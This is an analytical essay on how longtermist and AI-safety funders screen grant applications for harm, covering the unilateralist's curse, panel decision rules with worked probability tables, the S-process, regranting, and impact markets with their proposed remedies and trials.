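The fund's payout reports cover only the grants it made, not those it refused, but they show that managers also looked for possible harms in grants outside policy. In the 2021 report, Bergal considered whether a free online course on the economics of advanced AI might misrepresent longtermist ideas, but decided the grant was worth making because the economist who taught it was careful enough. Eth backed a company that detects pathogens in environmental samples partly because he saw defensive uses for its technology but no clear offensive ones.

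The fund's lists of borderline applications look like a better place to search. In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published fictionalised versions of applications it might accept at different levels of income. Managers scored each application from −5 to +5, and the fund was then paying for those that averaged at least 2.9. The managers said they would never fund a project they believed was harmful on balance, however much money they raised. For someone seeking a research stipend, the warning signs included deceitfulness and "problematic unilateral actions". These mostly concern the applicant's character and would reveal little about whether a policy was a good idea.

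One policy project that did well on the list was a $50,000 fellowship for a consultant to advise an American think tank on a new division for existential risk. The fund would probably have paid for this even if it had raised only $1 million over six months, a fifth of its target.

Another list, from late 2023, described promising applications that the fund had turned down for lack of money. One applicant, with less than three years of professional experience, wanted $40,000 to spend six months on AI policy and lobbying in Washington. Hilton thought funders considered it too dangerous to put inexperienced people like this in direct contact with policymakers, but the fund didn't mention any danger.

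In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published nine more cases that it had narrowly accepted or rejected, without saying which it had accepted. Four dealt with governance or policy. An international lawyer who was already advising international bodies on AI wanted $25,000 to finish a book about governing catastrophic risks. A doctoral student wanted $40,000 to study weaknesses in biotechnology and possible routes to bioterrorism. The student's work might help governments close those routes, but might also help a terrorist find one. The fund doesn't mention this risk in its description, or describe any of the other eight cases as potentially harmful.

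One would expect this even if the fund often rejected projects as harmful. It published the lists to show donors what their money would buy, and the managers would not have funded a project they thought would make the world worse, however much donors gave.

Some evidence suggests that such refusals took place in private. Linch (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, warned other donors that if a well-known project had no funding, other grantmakers had quite possibly already evaluated and refused it, sometimes for sensitive reasons they couldn't share. Bergal said that the fund had turned some projects down after receiving private information about a person, without telling the applicant what it was. Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, wrote that many of the projects existing funders passed over either were harmful on balance, in the funders' view, or had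 little upside. He didn't say how many fell into each group, so we can't tell from his account how much the screen mattered.

### The fund's successors

By the time the fund began to close in 2026, its managers had another reason to avoid policy projects. In 2019 the fund could only recommend grants, and the Centre for Effective Altruism ran its own checks before paying them (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). The manager who announced the fund's closure listed work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy among the grants that had caused the centre legal or reputational trouble. He wrote that over time he had begun to consider only grants the centre could handle.

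Most of the fund's remaining money will go through Lightcone Commons, a new platform started by Habryka. Its first round is expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million from several donors, including Tallinn and Moskovitz. American non-profits that lobby can apply, although Habryka was the fund manager most sceptical of policy work in 2022. Refusing a policy project may also matter less than it did when Hilton complained, because other grantmakers now run large policy programmes and rejected applicants have more funders to approach.

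The Transformative AI Fund, the official successor, lists AI governance as one of its main areas. In its launch announcement, EA Funds stresses speed and tolerance of failure, but does not set out a screen for harm or a separate bar for work with policymakers. It promises quarterly reports on what the new fund supports and why. EA Funds could make these reports more useful by including, without naming anyone, how many applications the managers refused mainly because of possible harm.

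Some of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers also started the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which launched in December 2023. In February 2025, the new fund's *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI* still said that it had not made any grants. By May 2026 the fund was supporting projects but had not yet published detailed announcements, according to Granted AI, a directory of grants. Its stated criteria are therefore better evidence of its approach than its grant record.

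Those criteria combine hits-based giving with a screen for harm. According to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, managers try to reject grants with a "sufficiently high probability of large downside risks". They worry most about work that might speed up AI, or make dangerous AI look safe and so lead people to relax. Bergal listed neither among the four harms for policy projects.

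The fund's example of a possible hit is a niche policy proposal, which might be completely ignored or might influence national governments. Being ignored would be a null failure. But a mistaken proposal would do the most harm if governments adopted it, and the example omits that possibility.

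## One supporter, a majority or a veto: how decision rules trade hits against harms

A fund that wants to reject dangerous projects needs a rule for when its managers disagree. If one enthusiastic manager can approve a grant, the fund will support more of the unusual ideas that become hits, but also more harmful projects that one person has misjudged. If every manager must agree, it will avoid most of the harmful projects but also reject most of the unusual ideas.

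### The most optimistic judge

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named the danger of letting one enthusiast decide. The curse arises when any one of several well-meaning people can go ahead with a project alone. Each person estimates, with some error, whether the project would do good. If it is harmful, most of them will hold back, but the one with the most optimistic estimate may go ahead, and everyone else has to live with the result. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. Adding people raises the risk, because the highest of ten estimates will usually be further above the truth than the highest of three.

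One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought them there in the mid-nineteenth century, but almost nobody did. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who wanted something to hunt, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the mathematical version, each person's estimate equals the project's true value plus a random error. If *p* is the chance that one person mistakes a harmful project for a good one, and *N* people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the project's true value is −1, each person has about a 16% chance of thinking it good. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about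 50%.

People who know about the curse can allow for it without talking to each other, by each asking whether the project would still look good if everyone else had decided against it. Bidders at auctions similarly bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is usually the person who overestimated it most. Bostrom and colleagues work out a case in which projects are as likely to be good as bad, and people's errors vary as much as the projects' true values. In a group of two, each person should then act only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and in a group of four, only if it is above 1. A LessWrong post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that people are wrong to think the curse affects every group, however its members reason.

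A grantmaker making this adjustment needs to know roughly how many others have considered the project and declined. Funders mostly keep their refusals private, so the grantmaker usually has to guess.

### Five evaluators and three rules

Members of a grant panel have an advantage over Austin's neighbours because they can agree on a decision rule in advance. Suppose each of five evaluators has a 10% chance of wrongly backing a harmful project and a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good one, and that their errors are independent.

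| Rule | Chance that the harmful project passes | Chance that the panel blocks the good project |
|---|---|---|
| One supporter is enough | 41% | 0.2% |
| Majority of the five | 0.9% | 16% |
| Any one member can veto | 0.001% | 83% |

The 41% is 1 − 0.9⁵, and the 83% is 1 − 0.7⁵. Each majority figure is the chance that at least three of the five evaluators make the same mistake.

A veto rule does poorly with good projects because the most pessimistic member decides, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. They also cite the Norse myth of Baldr, a dead god whom the goddess of the underworld agreed to release if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he was not released.

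Majority voting looks best in the table because each evaluator is assumed to recognise the good project 70% of the time. Many hits are projects that most experts would have turned down. If each evaluator has only a 30% chance of seeing the merit of a future hit, the panel will fund it 83% of the time when one supporter is enough, 16% when a majority is needed and 0.2% when any member can veto it. Karnofsky's preference in 2016 for leaving decisions to very few people makes sense for such projects.

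### Shared mistakes

Evaluators' errors are rarely independent. AI safety grantmakers, for example, read the same essays, know many of the same people and ask each other for advice. If all five evaluators always made the same mistakes, they would do no better than one. Under any of the decision rules, the harmful project would pass 10% of the time and the good one would be rejected 30% of the time.

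Real panels fall in between. Suppose the five members share a single judgement half the time and judge independently the other half. The harmful project then passes about 25% of the time with one supporter and about 5% of the time with a majority. A veto blocks the good project about 57% of the time. Correlation therefore makes the one-supporter rule less dangerous than the simple formula implies, and a majority much less protective. A four-to-one vote against a project is weak evidence if all four opponents got their opinion from the same colleague.

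The number of evaluators who see a project also depends on how many funders the applicant can approach. If a harmful project goes to four funders with five evaluators each, and any one evaluator's support is enough, the chance that at least one funder accepts it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If each funder requires a majority of its evaluators, the chance is about 3%. A careful fund can't reduce this risk much alone, since an applicant it rejects may go to a less careful one.

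Funders can reduce the danger by sharing what they know, though sharing also makes their errors more alike. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists for other donors what its evaluators would have recommended with another $5 million or $15 million. Under the larger budget, METR, which tests what AI systems can do, would have received an extra $1.21 million. Donors who follow the list benefit from twelve people's work but also repeat any mistakes those people made.

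### A champion or two votes out of three

The Long-Term Future Fund used to follow something close to the one-supporter rule. One of its managers wrote in 2022 that it generally funded a project if at least one manager was excited about it, and that there was a high bar for vetoing a grant that a colleague was championing. By 2023, it was using the managers' average score, with a threshold of 2.9. If the managers applied that threshold strictly, one enthusiastic manager was no longer enough to get a project funded when colleagues saw little merit in it. A project that got +5, the highest score, from its champion and +1 from each of two colleagues would average only 2.3.

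The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with suffering on an enormous scale, runs a much smaller fund. Its three managers decide "by a simple majority", according to its *CLR Fund* page, which lists 46 past grants. With the error rates in the table, requiring two votes out of three would let through about 3% of harmful projects and block about 22% of good ones.

In 2021 the fund gave the University of Michigan $251,060 for research on AI systems that bargain with each other. Its managers disagreed about the merit of this line of research but concluded that the grant was a bet worth taking. If each manager had held a veto, one sceptic could have stopped the grant.

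The fund's 2020 grant of $47,409 to Animal Ethics is more informative about harm. The charity wanted academics and animal advocates to take the suffering of wild animals seriously. The fund's managers worried that the idea might lead activists to do something reckless, such as campaign for the destruction of rainforests. They made the grant because they thought Animal Ethics understood the danger and presented the subject carefully, but they planned to check whether such work was reliably valuable before considering another. The managers explained specifically what could go wrong. Hilton's rejected applicants said they had been unable to get that kind of detail from the Long-Term Future Fund.

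### The S-process

Tallinn's grants go through a panel procedure called the S-process, or "simulation process", which he developed with Habryka and Andrew Critch. Its basic form has six "recommenders". In 2025 it had twelve, spread over a main track and two smaller ones for work on freedom and on fairness.

An applicant normally has to pass an earlier gate. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules for 2026, every application is also a request for a "speculation grant", a quick payment that a trusted person called a speculator can approve. A recommender can admit an application without one, but more than 95% of the applications that past panels evaluated had received such a grant. The recommenders then work through these steps:

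1. Each recommender estimates how much good every additional dollar would do at each organisation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender in 2025 and in an earlier round, described three settings for this: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between them.
2. The recommenders meet to discuss their estimates, vote on which applications to talk about, and revise their numbers.
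3. Tallinn makes a similar set of curves for the recommenders themselves, to show how much he wants to defer to each one as the sums grow.
4. Software gives the recommenders turns at allocating money. On each turn, the money goes wherever that recommender thinks it would do the most good, given what the organisation has already received.
5. Tallinn adjusts the results and decides what to pay.

Because recommenders take turns, one of them can fund a project that the others consider worthless. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) acknowledged when announcing a 2023 round that the system generally favours whatever "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" and doesn't represent the group's average opinion. Recommenders who strongly objected to a grant could publicly disapprove by having an asterisk printed beside it. An asterisk would not have blocked the grant, and nobody used one in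 that round.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has since added the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated panel member that allocates money according to the average of everyone's estimates. It accounted for $1.69 million of the $19.01 million in the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025. Individual recommenders still directed about nine-tenths of the money in both years.

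Individual recommenders' choices often differed from the simulated average. In the 2025 round the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, nearly all of it from recommenders on the freedom track. Under the simulated average, the institute would have received nothing. AI Safety Camp got $200,000 from that track alone. About a third of all the recommendations came from a single track. These figures somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because an organisation that one recommender has already funded well has less use for money from the next. But they suggest that a panel bound by its average opinion would have made quite different grants.

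The S-process does not treat harm separately. A recommender who thinks a project is dangerous can give it nothing and try to persuade the others, and Tallinn can refuse to pay. He can also give more than the panel recommends. In 2023 he gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's group at MIT before the round had finished, and the process later recommended only $223,000. Speculation grants go out before the discussion, so a recommender who notices a danger may be too late to stop them. In 2025 these early grants exceeded the panel's recommendations by $590,000, which is under 2% of the total.

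Mowshowitz thought applicants learned from the process to avoid salient harms, those a recommender would readily notice. An applicant needs one enthusiast, and an obvious danger gives the other recommenders a reason to dissuade that person. But the most noticeable dangers are not always the largest. Suppose a group plans to hold a protest and to publish a new way of training AI systems. It may drop the protest, because everyone on the panel can picture it going wrong, and still publish the paper, which might do more harm.

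For 2026, Tallinn's fund added rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders and $2 million to $4 million to give. The new rounds should bring in projects that a panel of AI specialists would have ignored. They also let more people get a project funded on their own judgement, in fields where the fund has less experience of what can go wrong.

### Outside experts

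Funds can create a veto without meaning to. During the argument over policy grants in 2022, Hilton passed on a worry he had heard from someone who worked in policy. A fund manager who knows little about policy might ask several outside experts about a risky-looking proposal and, to be safe, reject it if any of them objects. If the experts have very different views, each will object to different projects, and together they may block nearly everything. Hilton stressed that he had no idea whether this happened.

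His worry follows from how errors add up when any one expert can veto a project. If six experts each wrongly object to 30% of good projects, and their errors are independent, together they will block 88% of them. Bergal had said that people in policy disagreed surprisingly often about which projects were good, so their errors may well be fairly independent, in which case a veto would block more good projects than if the experts tended to make the same mistakes.

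The fund's managers gave two answers. The first was that the bar for vetoes was high, but that bar applied to managers, and Hilton was asking about outsiders. The second was that the fund rarely asked more than one or two experts. The manager who gave the second answer conceded that on policy and biological risks, a negative opinion from the expert probably meant no grant, and that the fund might consult more experts about policy than about other subjects.

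This makes the problem smaller than Hilton feared, but with the same 30% error rate, one expert with a veto still blocks 30% of good projects, and two block 51%. The fund could have kept most of the benefit of the advice by asking experts only whether a project would hurt someone, and how. An expert who replies "I don't think this will work" is predicting a null failure, which a hits-based funder has already agreed to risk. Only an expert who can describe how the project would do harm has given a reason for a veto. Some people in the discussion also wanted the fund to consider naming its advisers, so that others could judge how much weight to give their opinions, though that might make the advisers less frank.

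### Regranting

The FTX Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, trusted individuals more than any of these funds did. In 2022 it gave more than a hundred people their own budgets, an arrangement known as regranting. Each regrantor found projects and decided which to recommend and for how much. The fund's staff reviewed recommendations mainly for reasons to reject them, such as a serious danger to the public, a conflict of interest or a legal problem, and did not try to reassess a project's benefits.

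The staff needed this check because there were many regrantors. If a hundred people independently consider a harmful project, and each has only a 1% chance of wrongly backing it, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. If staff catch four in five such mistakes, the chance that the project gets funded falls to about 13%. Staff could check fairly quickly, since looking for a serious danger takes less time than estimating how much good an obscure research project might do.

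Nobody can say how well the check worked, because the programme ended within a year. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, after Bankman-Fried used customers' deposits to support his trading firm. The Future Fund's staff resigned, grantees lost money the fund had promised them, and some worried that the bankrupt company would demand back what they had already spent. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

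Even a perfect review of every regrantor's recommendations could not have prevented the customers' losses, because the harm came from the donor. The programme had also spread its decisions over a hundred people to avoid depending on any one person's judgement, but all of its money came from one person. Anyone vetting donors would have to ask where the money comes from and what happens to grantees if it stops, which are different questions from whether a project is safe.

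Manifund, a funding website that grew out of the prediction market Manifold, continued the idea on a smaller scale and was still giving regrantors budgets in 2025. Its regrantors explain their grants in public, where anyone can comment, and its staff mainly check that a grant is legal and unlikely to do serious harm. Public comments can bring in a critic the regrantor would never have thought to ask. They work less well for the most dangerous projects, because a critic who publicly explains how a biology project could go wrong might give a terrorist instructions. Bostrom and colleagues recommend sharing information as a first defence against the curse, but with the same caveat.

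Tallinn's evaluators seem to have had some confidence in Manifund. In the simulation with an extra $5 million, Manifold for Charity, the non-profit behind Manifund, received the second-largest amount, $580,000, either for the site itself or for a project it hosts.

### A veto for harm alone

The regranting programmes asked separately whether anyone thought a project could be a hit and whether it could do serious harm, two questions that a single vote combines. An invented example shows the value of separating them. Suppose a fund receives proposals for twenty projects that would become hits, each worth 100 units, and ten that would be harmful. Each of five evaluators has a 30% chance of backing each hit and a 10% chance of backing each harmful project. Four other people review the projects only for harm. Each has a 60% chance of noticing the danger in a harmful project and a 10% chance of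 raising a false alarm about a hit. All errors are independent, and the example ignores the cost of the grants.

| Rule | Total value if each harm costs 100 units | Total value if each harm costs 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five evaluators | about 320 | about 240 |
| One supporter | about 1,250 | about −2,430 |
| One supporter, unless two reviewers see harm | about 1,500 | about 840 |
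| One supporter, unless any reviewer sees harm | about 1,080 | about 990 |

The majority rule does little harm but misses most of the hits. The one-supporter rule works well when harms are about as large as hits, but is disastrous when they are ten times larger. Adding a harm review to the one-supporter rule, with two objections needed to block a project, gives better results than either rule alone in both cases. The review stops 82% of the harmful projects that found a supporter and loses only 5% of the hits.

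Whether one objection should be enough to reject a project depends on the size of the possible harm. In this example, a one-objection rule stops 97% of the harmful projects but also 34% of the hits, because each extra reviewer is another chance for a false alarm. The rule is worthwhile only if a harmful project does more than about 770 units of damage, nearly eight times the value of a hit. A fund could therefore require two objections to reject most projects, but only one when the worst case is a catastrophe.

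Combining wide freedom to propose projects with a veto reserved for harm can therefore keep most of the benefits of each. This works only if the reviewers don't share the supporters' mistakes, or each other's. If the four reviewers always reached the same conclusion, they would stop only 60% of the harmful projects that found a supporter. With harms of 1,000 units, the total would then fall from about 840 to about −140.

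Independent reviewers may be hard to find. Bostrom and colleagues observe that a vote among the people able to carry out a project can be skewed, because some who thought it a bad idea never acquired the ability. Similarly, someone who thinks a kind of AI research is dangerous is unlikely to become a specialist in funding it. A fund that wants a useful harm review should therefore look for some reviewers outside the circle its regrantors come from. It should also make them describe the harm they foresee, or they will start to veto projects they merely find unpromising.

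One objection to restraining enthusiasts at all is that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and also that a whistleblower such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among his colleagues. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* starts from this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that a bias towards it may have been a useful correction. Longtermist philanthropy needs that correction much less, because it sets out to find unpopular ideas. A harm veto also interferes with mavericks less than a majority vote does, since it can block their projects only on grounds of safety.

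A fund doesn't need such a review for every grant. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the problem. He thinks the curse matters most where society lacks such protection, as with rare disasters, badly regulated activities and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. Protection varies even within AI safety. Other mathematicians will check a flawed proof before anyone relies on it, but no later check can undo the theft of a file of answers about biological weapons.

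## Impact markets, which reward successes but do not charge for harms

Every funder described so far pays for a project before anyone knows how it will turn out. In an impact market, private investors would pay first, and a philanthropist would buy them out later if the project did good. The investors would bear the cost of projects that achieve nothing, which makes the idea attractive to hits-based funders. But investors would have a reason to back projects that everyone, including themselves, expects to do harm.

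### How the market would work

Paul Christiano and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, both proposed markets of this kind. Scott Alexander, a blogger who runs a programme called ACX Grants, worked through the practical details in *Impact Markets* (2022). His example is a project that needs $1 million to cure malaria in Senegal and would do $5 million worth of good. Under the design he preferred, it would go like this:

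1. The founder issues an impact certificate, a tradable claim to the credit for the project, and splits it into 10,000 shares at $100 each.
2. Investors promise to buy shares. Nobody pays until the promises add up to $1 million, because half a medicine factory cures nobody.
3. The founder carries out the project. Investors can trade their shares in the meantime.
4. A philanthropic funder looks at the results. If the project worked, the funder buys the certificate for $5 million, or $500 a share. If it didn't, nobody buys, and the investors lose their money.

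The last step is called retroactive funding. The funder does not have to predict which projects will work, because by then it is usually clear which ones did.

A skilled investor can also make successes cheaper. Suppose one in four such projects succeeds and each costs $1 million. A funder who can't tell which will succeed spends $4 million per success. An investor whose picks succeed half the time spends $2 million. Alexander notes that both gain if the funder pays the investor any price between $2 million and $4 million for each success.

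### A price that cannot fall below zero

Suppose a project has an even chance of doing 100 units of good or 200 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50, so no careful philanthropist would fund it. For an investor, though, a failure is less bad. If the project succeeds, a funder pays 100 for the certificate. If it ends in disaster, nobody buys the certificate, which is then worth zero rather than minus 200. Before the outcome is known, the certificate is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. If the project costs 30 to carry out, the investor can expect a profit of 20.

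Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author who posts as Ofer made this argument in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022). They thought Ryan Carey had probably noticed the problem first. Dawn Drescher, who was helping to build such a market, had already named it "distribution mismatch", because the range of an investor's possible profits doesn't match the range of a project's possible effects. In an impact market, the people who decide which charitable projects go ahead would have limited liability, as ordinary shareholders do.

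Alexander accepted the point and applied it to malaria. If his Senegal project also had a 25% chance of side effects that did $100 million of damage, it would do about $20 million of net harm on average. Investors would still expect to get back $3.75 million (0.75 × $5 million) on their $1 million.

A reply to the critique explains why short sellers, who bet that a price will fall and so push down inflated prices in many markets, can't do the same here. Suppose a harmful project has a 10% chance of turning out well, in which case its certificate will be worth $1 million, and nothing otherwise. The certificate is worth $100,000 today. Someone who thinks the other 90% includes a catastrophe would still agree with that price, and would lose money on average by betting on a lower one.

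Careful funders can't push the price down much either, because speculators value certificates by the most they expect any future funder to pay. Ofer used OpenAI as an example, without claiming that it was harmful. Certificates sold by its founders could have been worth $100 million if investors saw a 10% chance that a later funder would pay $1 billion for them, even if everyone at the time thought OpenAI was a bad idea. The unilateralist's curse requires at least one person to believe that a harmful project is good, but an impact market could fund the project even if nobody believed that.

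Drescher and her colleagues replied that very few investors would put significant money into a project that the main funders hadn't said they wanted. That is probably true of expensive projects. In the example above, where the project costs 30 and has an even chance of success, investors expect to break even only if they are at least 60% sure that somebody will pay 100 for a success. If the project costs 5, they need to be only 10% sure. But some of the projects that worried the critics are cheap, such as a forum post with an important insight into how to build advanced AI.

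### Projects that only a market would fund

Ofer also argued that if a project goes ahead only because there is an impact market, every ordinary funder must have passed it over. Ofer first wrote that such projects seem selected for being harmful, but later said only that they are more likely than others to be harmful.

The softer version is right, but rejection is weak evidence that a project is harmful. Alexander could fund only 38 of the 656 applications to ACX Grants, about 6%, and many of the rest were presumably just weaker or harder to judge. If 50 of every 1,000 applications are harmful and funders accept 60 harmless ones, harmful projects make up 5% of all applications and 5.3% of the rejected ones.

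The investors' own choices matter much more. Suppose they back 5% of the 890 harmless rejects, about 45, but half of the harmful ones, because those have the largest possible successes. Then 25 of the 70 projects they fund, about 36%, are harmful. If the investors don't favour the harmful projects, the share stays near 5%. The claim about selection therefore depends on the argument about prices and adds little to it.

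Ofer also proposed a way to judge the market as a whole. If effective altruist funders set aside $10 million to buy certificates five years later, some projects will get investment because of that promise, and others will go without because the money is no longer available for ordinary grants. The market is worthwhile only if the first group does more good than the second. Ofer tentatively thought the first group would do less good, because a funder would have judged each project in the second to be good on balance, while projects in the first needed only a chance of turning out very well.

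Defenders can answer that investors will find excellent projects that funders never hear about. Ofer agreed that investors would find some. The two sides disagree about whether those projects would outweigh the harmful ones, and nobody has data on that.

### The comparison with start-ups

One commenter asked why impact markets should meet a higher standard than ordinary start-up investing, which has the same fault. Investors already profit from companies that do harm, and the final buyers in an impact market would at least be trying to do good. Another observed that limited liability is historically unusual, and that its defenders accept some reckless ventures in exchange for more new ventures overall.

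But ordinary companies face some checks. As one reply in the thread put it, a start-up usually grows if its product is good and stops if it is bad, and people it hurts can sue. These checks work badly for a single act with lasting effects. Nobody can withdraw dangerous research after publication, and a court can't compensate the victims of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

An impact market would also pay for things that ordinary investors ignore. Ofer's examples include an aggressive recruitment campaign for effective altruism and a published list of the most dangerous virology experiments, which might help to stop those experiments or might give someone the idea of doing them. Neither is likely to make much money today. Where a company could already raise money for a harmful project, a new market adds little harm or good.

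Drescher's team offered a better comparison, to prize contests. These also pay for results without fining losers for the damage they do, yet they don't routinely cause catastrophes. That is somewhat reassuring about small markets with a fixed list of buyers, but less so about a market that lets investors put large sums into risky projects years before anyone awards a prize.

### Refusing to pay for lucky gambles

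Funders could announce that they won't buy a certificate if the project was a bad bet when it began, however well it turned out. If every possible buyer followed this rule, and investors believed they would, such a project's certificate would be worth nothing from the start. Alexander thought funders should do this, though he admitted that it reduces the appeal of a system meant to spare them from predicting results. He thought it somewhat easier to tell whether a project could have done harm than whether it would succeed.

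After a success, though, hindsight makes the danger look smaller than it was. Another commenter suggested that people could post warnings early, so that later funders would know which successes to refuse to reward. Ofer replied that people in this community usually avoid criticising each other's work in public, and that a warning about a dangerous experiment can spread dangerous information.

Drescher had proposed a formal version of the rule, called attributed impact. A funder would value a project at the lower of its actual result and the value a reasonable person would have expected beforehand. The harmful project had an expected value of −50, so a funder would pay nothing for it even after it had done 100 units of good.

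Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubted that funders would stick to this. "Buy impact that you like" is a much simpler rule, so it will spread more easily, and anyone with money can become a funder. They also warned that a founder could sell certificates in a safe project and later add dangerous work to it. Drescher's team answered that the certificate wouldn't cover the new work. That answer works for a certificate in a particular paper, but not for one in "starting an AI safety organisation".

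The cap also discourages hits-based giving. A project with a 10% chance of doing 1,000 units of good and a 90% chance of doing nothing has an expected value of 100, so under the cap a funder pays only 100 if it succeeds. Investors therefore expect to get back 10 on average, and won't back the project if it costs 20, even though it would be an excellent use of the money. A funder could make up for the failures by paying ten times the capped amount, but would first have to work out that the odds were one in ten, which is the kind of prediction the market was supposed to leave to investors.

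A milder rule would pay in full for any success that was a good bet beforehand and nothing for other successes. This keeps the reward for long shots and stops projects like the one with an expected value of −50. But it doesn't distinguish between a safe project and one that was only just worth the risk.

### Making investors pay for harm

Other commenters wanted to remove the floor of zero, for example by having founders put down a deposit that the funder would destroy if the project did harm. The organisers could start with small deposits and raise them until harmful projects became rare. Someone would still have to decide how large a deposit each project needs, and a founder who did great damage would lose no more than the deposit.

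A more ambitious proposal would require anyone selling a certificate to buy insurance against the full cost of any harm. A trusted board would assess the damage afterwards, and insurers would try to predict it when setting premiums. The commenter who explained this gave the example of Bob, whose project has an even chance of saving one life or killing two people. An insurer would charge him the value of one life (0.5 × 2), but his certificate would be worth only half a life before the outcome is known, so he would drop the project. He would have to buy the insurance at the start, because if he could wait until he had succeeded, he would pay almost nothing for it.

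The table compares the rules on three invented projects. It shows each certificate's value to an investor before the outcome, ignoring the project's cost and assuming that funders know the odds and follow the rule. The last column subtracts a fair premium.

| Project | Expected value | Pay for any success | Cap at value expected beforehand | Pay in full if it was a good bet | Pay for any success, with insurance |
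|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of +1,000, otherwise nothing | 100 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Even chance of +100 or −90 | 5 | 50 | 2.5 | 50 | 5 |
| Even chance of +100 or −200 | −50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | −50 |

Only insurance makes the investor's return equal the project's expected value in all three cases, so it is the best of these remedies in theory. But it fails for the largest harms because insurers can go bankrupt. If a project has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage, a fair premium would be $10 billion. An insurer with $1 billion can't lose more than that, so it could charge as little as $10 million and still break even. The limit on losses now protects the insurer instead of the investor. Insurance also fails if the disaster kills everyone, because nobody will be left to make a claim.

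One of the commenters who wanted harmful certificates to turn into debts also worried that markets might underprice the risk of rare catastrophes. In a market, whoever has the most extreme opinion sets the price, and people who are badly wrong eventually lose their money and leave. That can work for frequent risks, but an insurer who charges far too little to cover rare catastrophes may look successful for decades.

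### What the organisers changed

Drescher and two colleagues answered the critique at length. They said they had spent June 2021 to March 2022 thinking almost exclusively about the dangers. They still considered impact markets the best thing they could work on, partly because investors would take over much of the evaluating. A funder who expected one grant in ten to succeed would have about a tenth as much evaluating to do.

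They had already dropped a plan to use a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls, and safety was a core reason. Their market ran on an ordinary server, so they could delete a certificate or shut the market down. After the critique, they said they would not hold another contest in July, would set up a regular working group on risk, and would consult well-known people interested in the idea. They also offered Ofer and Cotton-Barratt places on a committee to vet certificates.

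These precautions were sensible for a small experiment, but Ofer asked how long they would last, since the team had earlier favoured a decentralised market. Shutting down a successful market would also wipe out the savings of people who had bought certificates in good faith, so the decision would become harder the longer the market ran.

The critics also saw a conflict of interest. Someone who builds an impact market might later sell certificates for that work, and so profit if the market does good but lose little if it does harm. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt therefore wanted donors to fund such work only in advance. The organisers said they would never enter their own certificates in a contest they were judging, and were open to staying out of other contests too. They had already accepted entries about impact markets for the current round and did not want to reverse that, but were ready to exclude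 such entries in future.

### The trials

Alexander tried an impact market with Manifund, which its founders had set up to create such markets. In *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* (2023), he offered to buy certificates with money from his donors and subscribers. Investors had to prove that they met the American income or wealth test for buying unregistered securities. *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* (2023) reports that investors funded 18 projects in the hope of a share of at least $20,000. Some projects collapsed and their investors lost everything, while others did far better than investors had predicted. Five judges, including Alexander, decided what each project had been worth.

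The trial avoided the problem of harm mainly because all its projects involved forecasting, and a failed forecasting website is very unlikely to hurt anyone. Investors also knew who the main buyer would be, and the sums were too small to tempt speculators. The trial showed that people will invest in certificates, but it did not test whether a market would fund a dangerous project.

The 2024 round was closer to what the critics had feared. According to Manifund, Alexander gave direct grants to some applicants and offered the rest the chance to join an impact market. Investors were therefore choosing among projects that an ordinary funder had passed over, in fields that included biotechnology and AI alignment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund were among the possible buyers a year later. But investors put only about $50,000 into 12 of these projects, while Alexander's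 direct grants came to $1.35 million for 33 others. Investors could also win money only for charity, so they had little reason to back a project they thought harmful.

Interest has since faded. In *What happened to impact markets?*, one of Manifund's founders recalls offering a session on the subject and getting no sign-ups. In the short term, Manifund plans to support regrantors and expand its main platform, where people fund projects in advance. A reader commented on the post that the markets have struggled because most of the work they reward would have happened anyway, and because people won't rely on a reward they aren't sure of getting. Neither reason concerns harm, and impact markets stayed too small to show whether the critics were right.

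### The same incentive inside a foundation

An ordinary grantmaker can face the same incentive without any certificates. Suppose a foundation praises its staff for hits, forgives projects that achieve nothing because it expects many of them, and never traces harms back to the person who approved the grant. A staff member can fund either a safe project worth 40 units or the gamble with an even chance of +100 or −200. If praise is proportional to visible success, the staff member earns an average of 50 units of praise for the gamble and 40 for the safe project, though the gamble is worse for the world by an average of 90 units.

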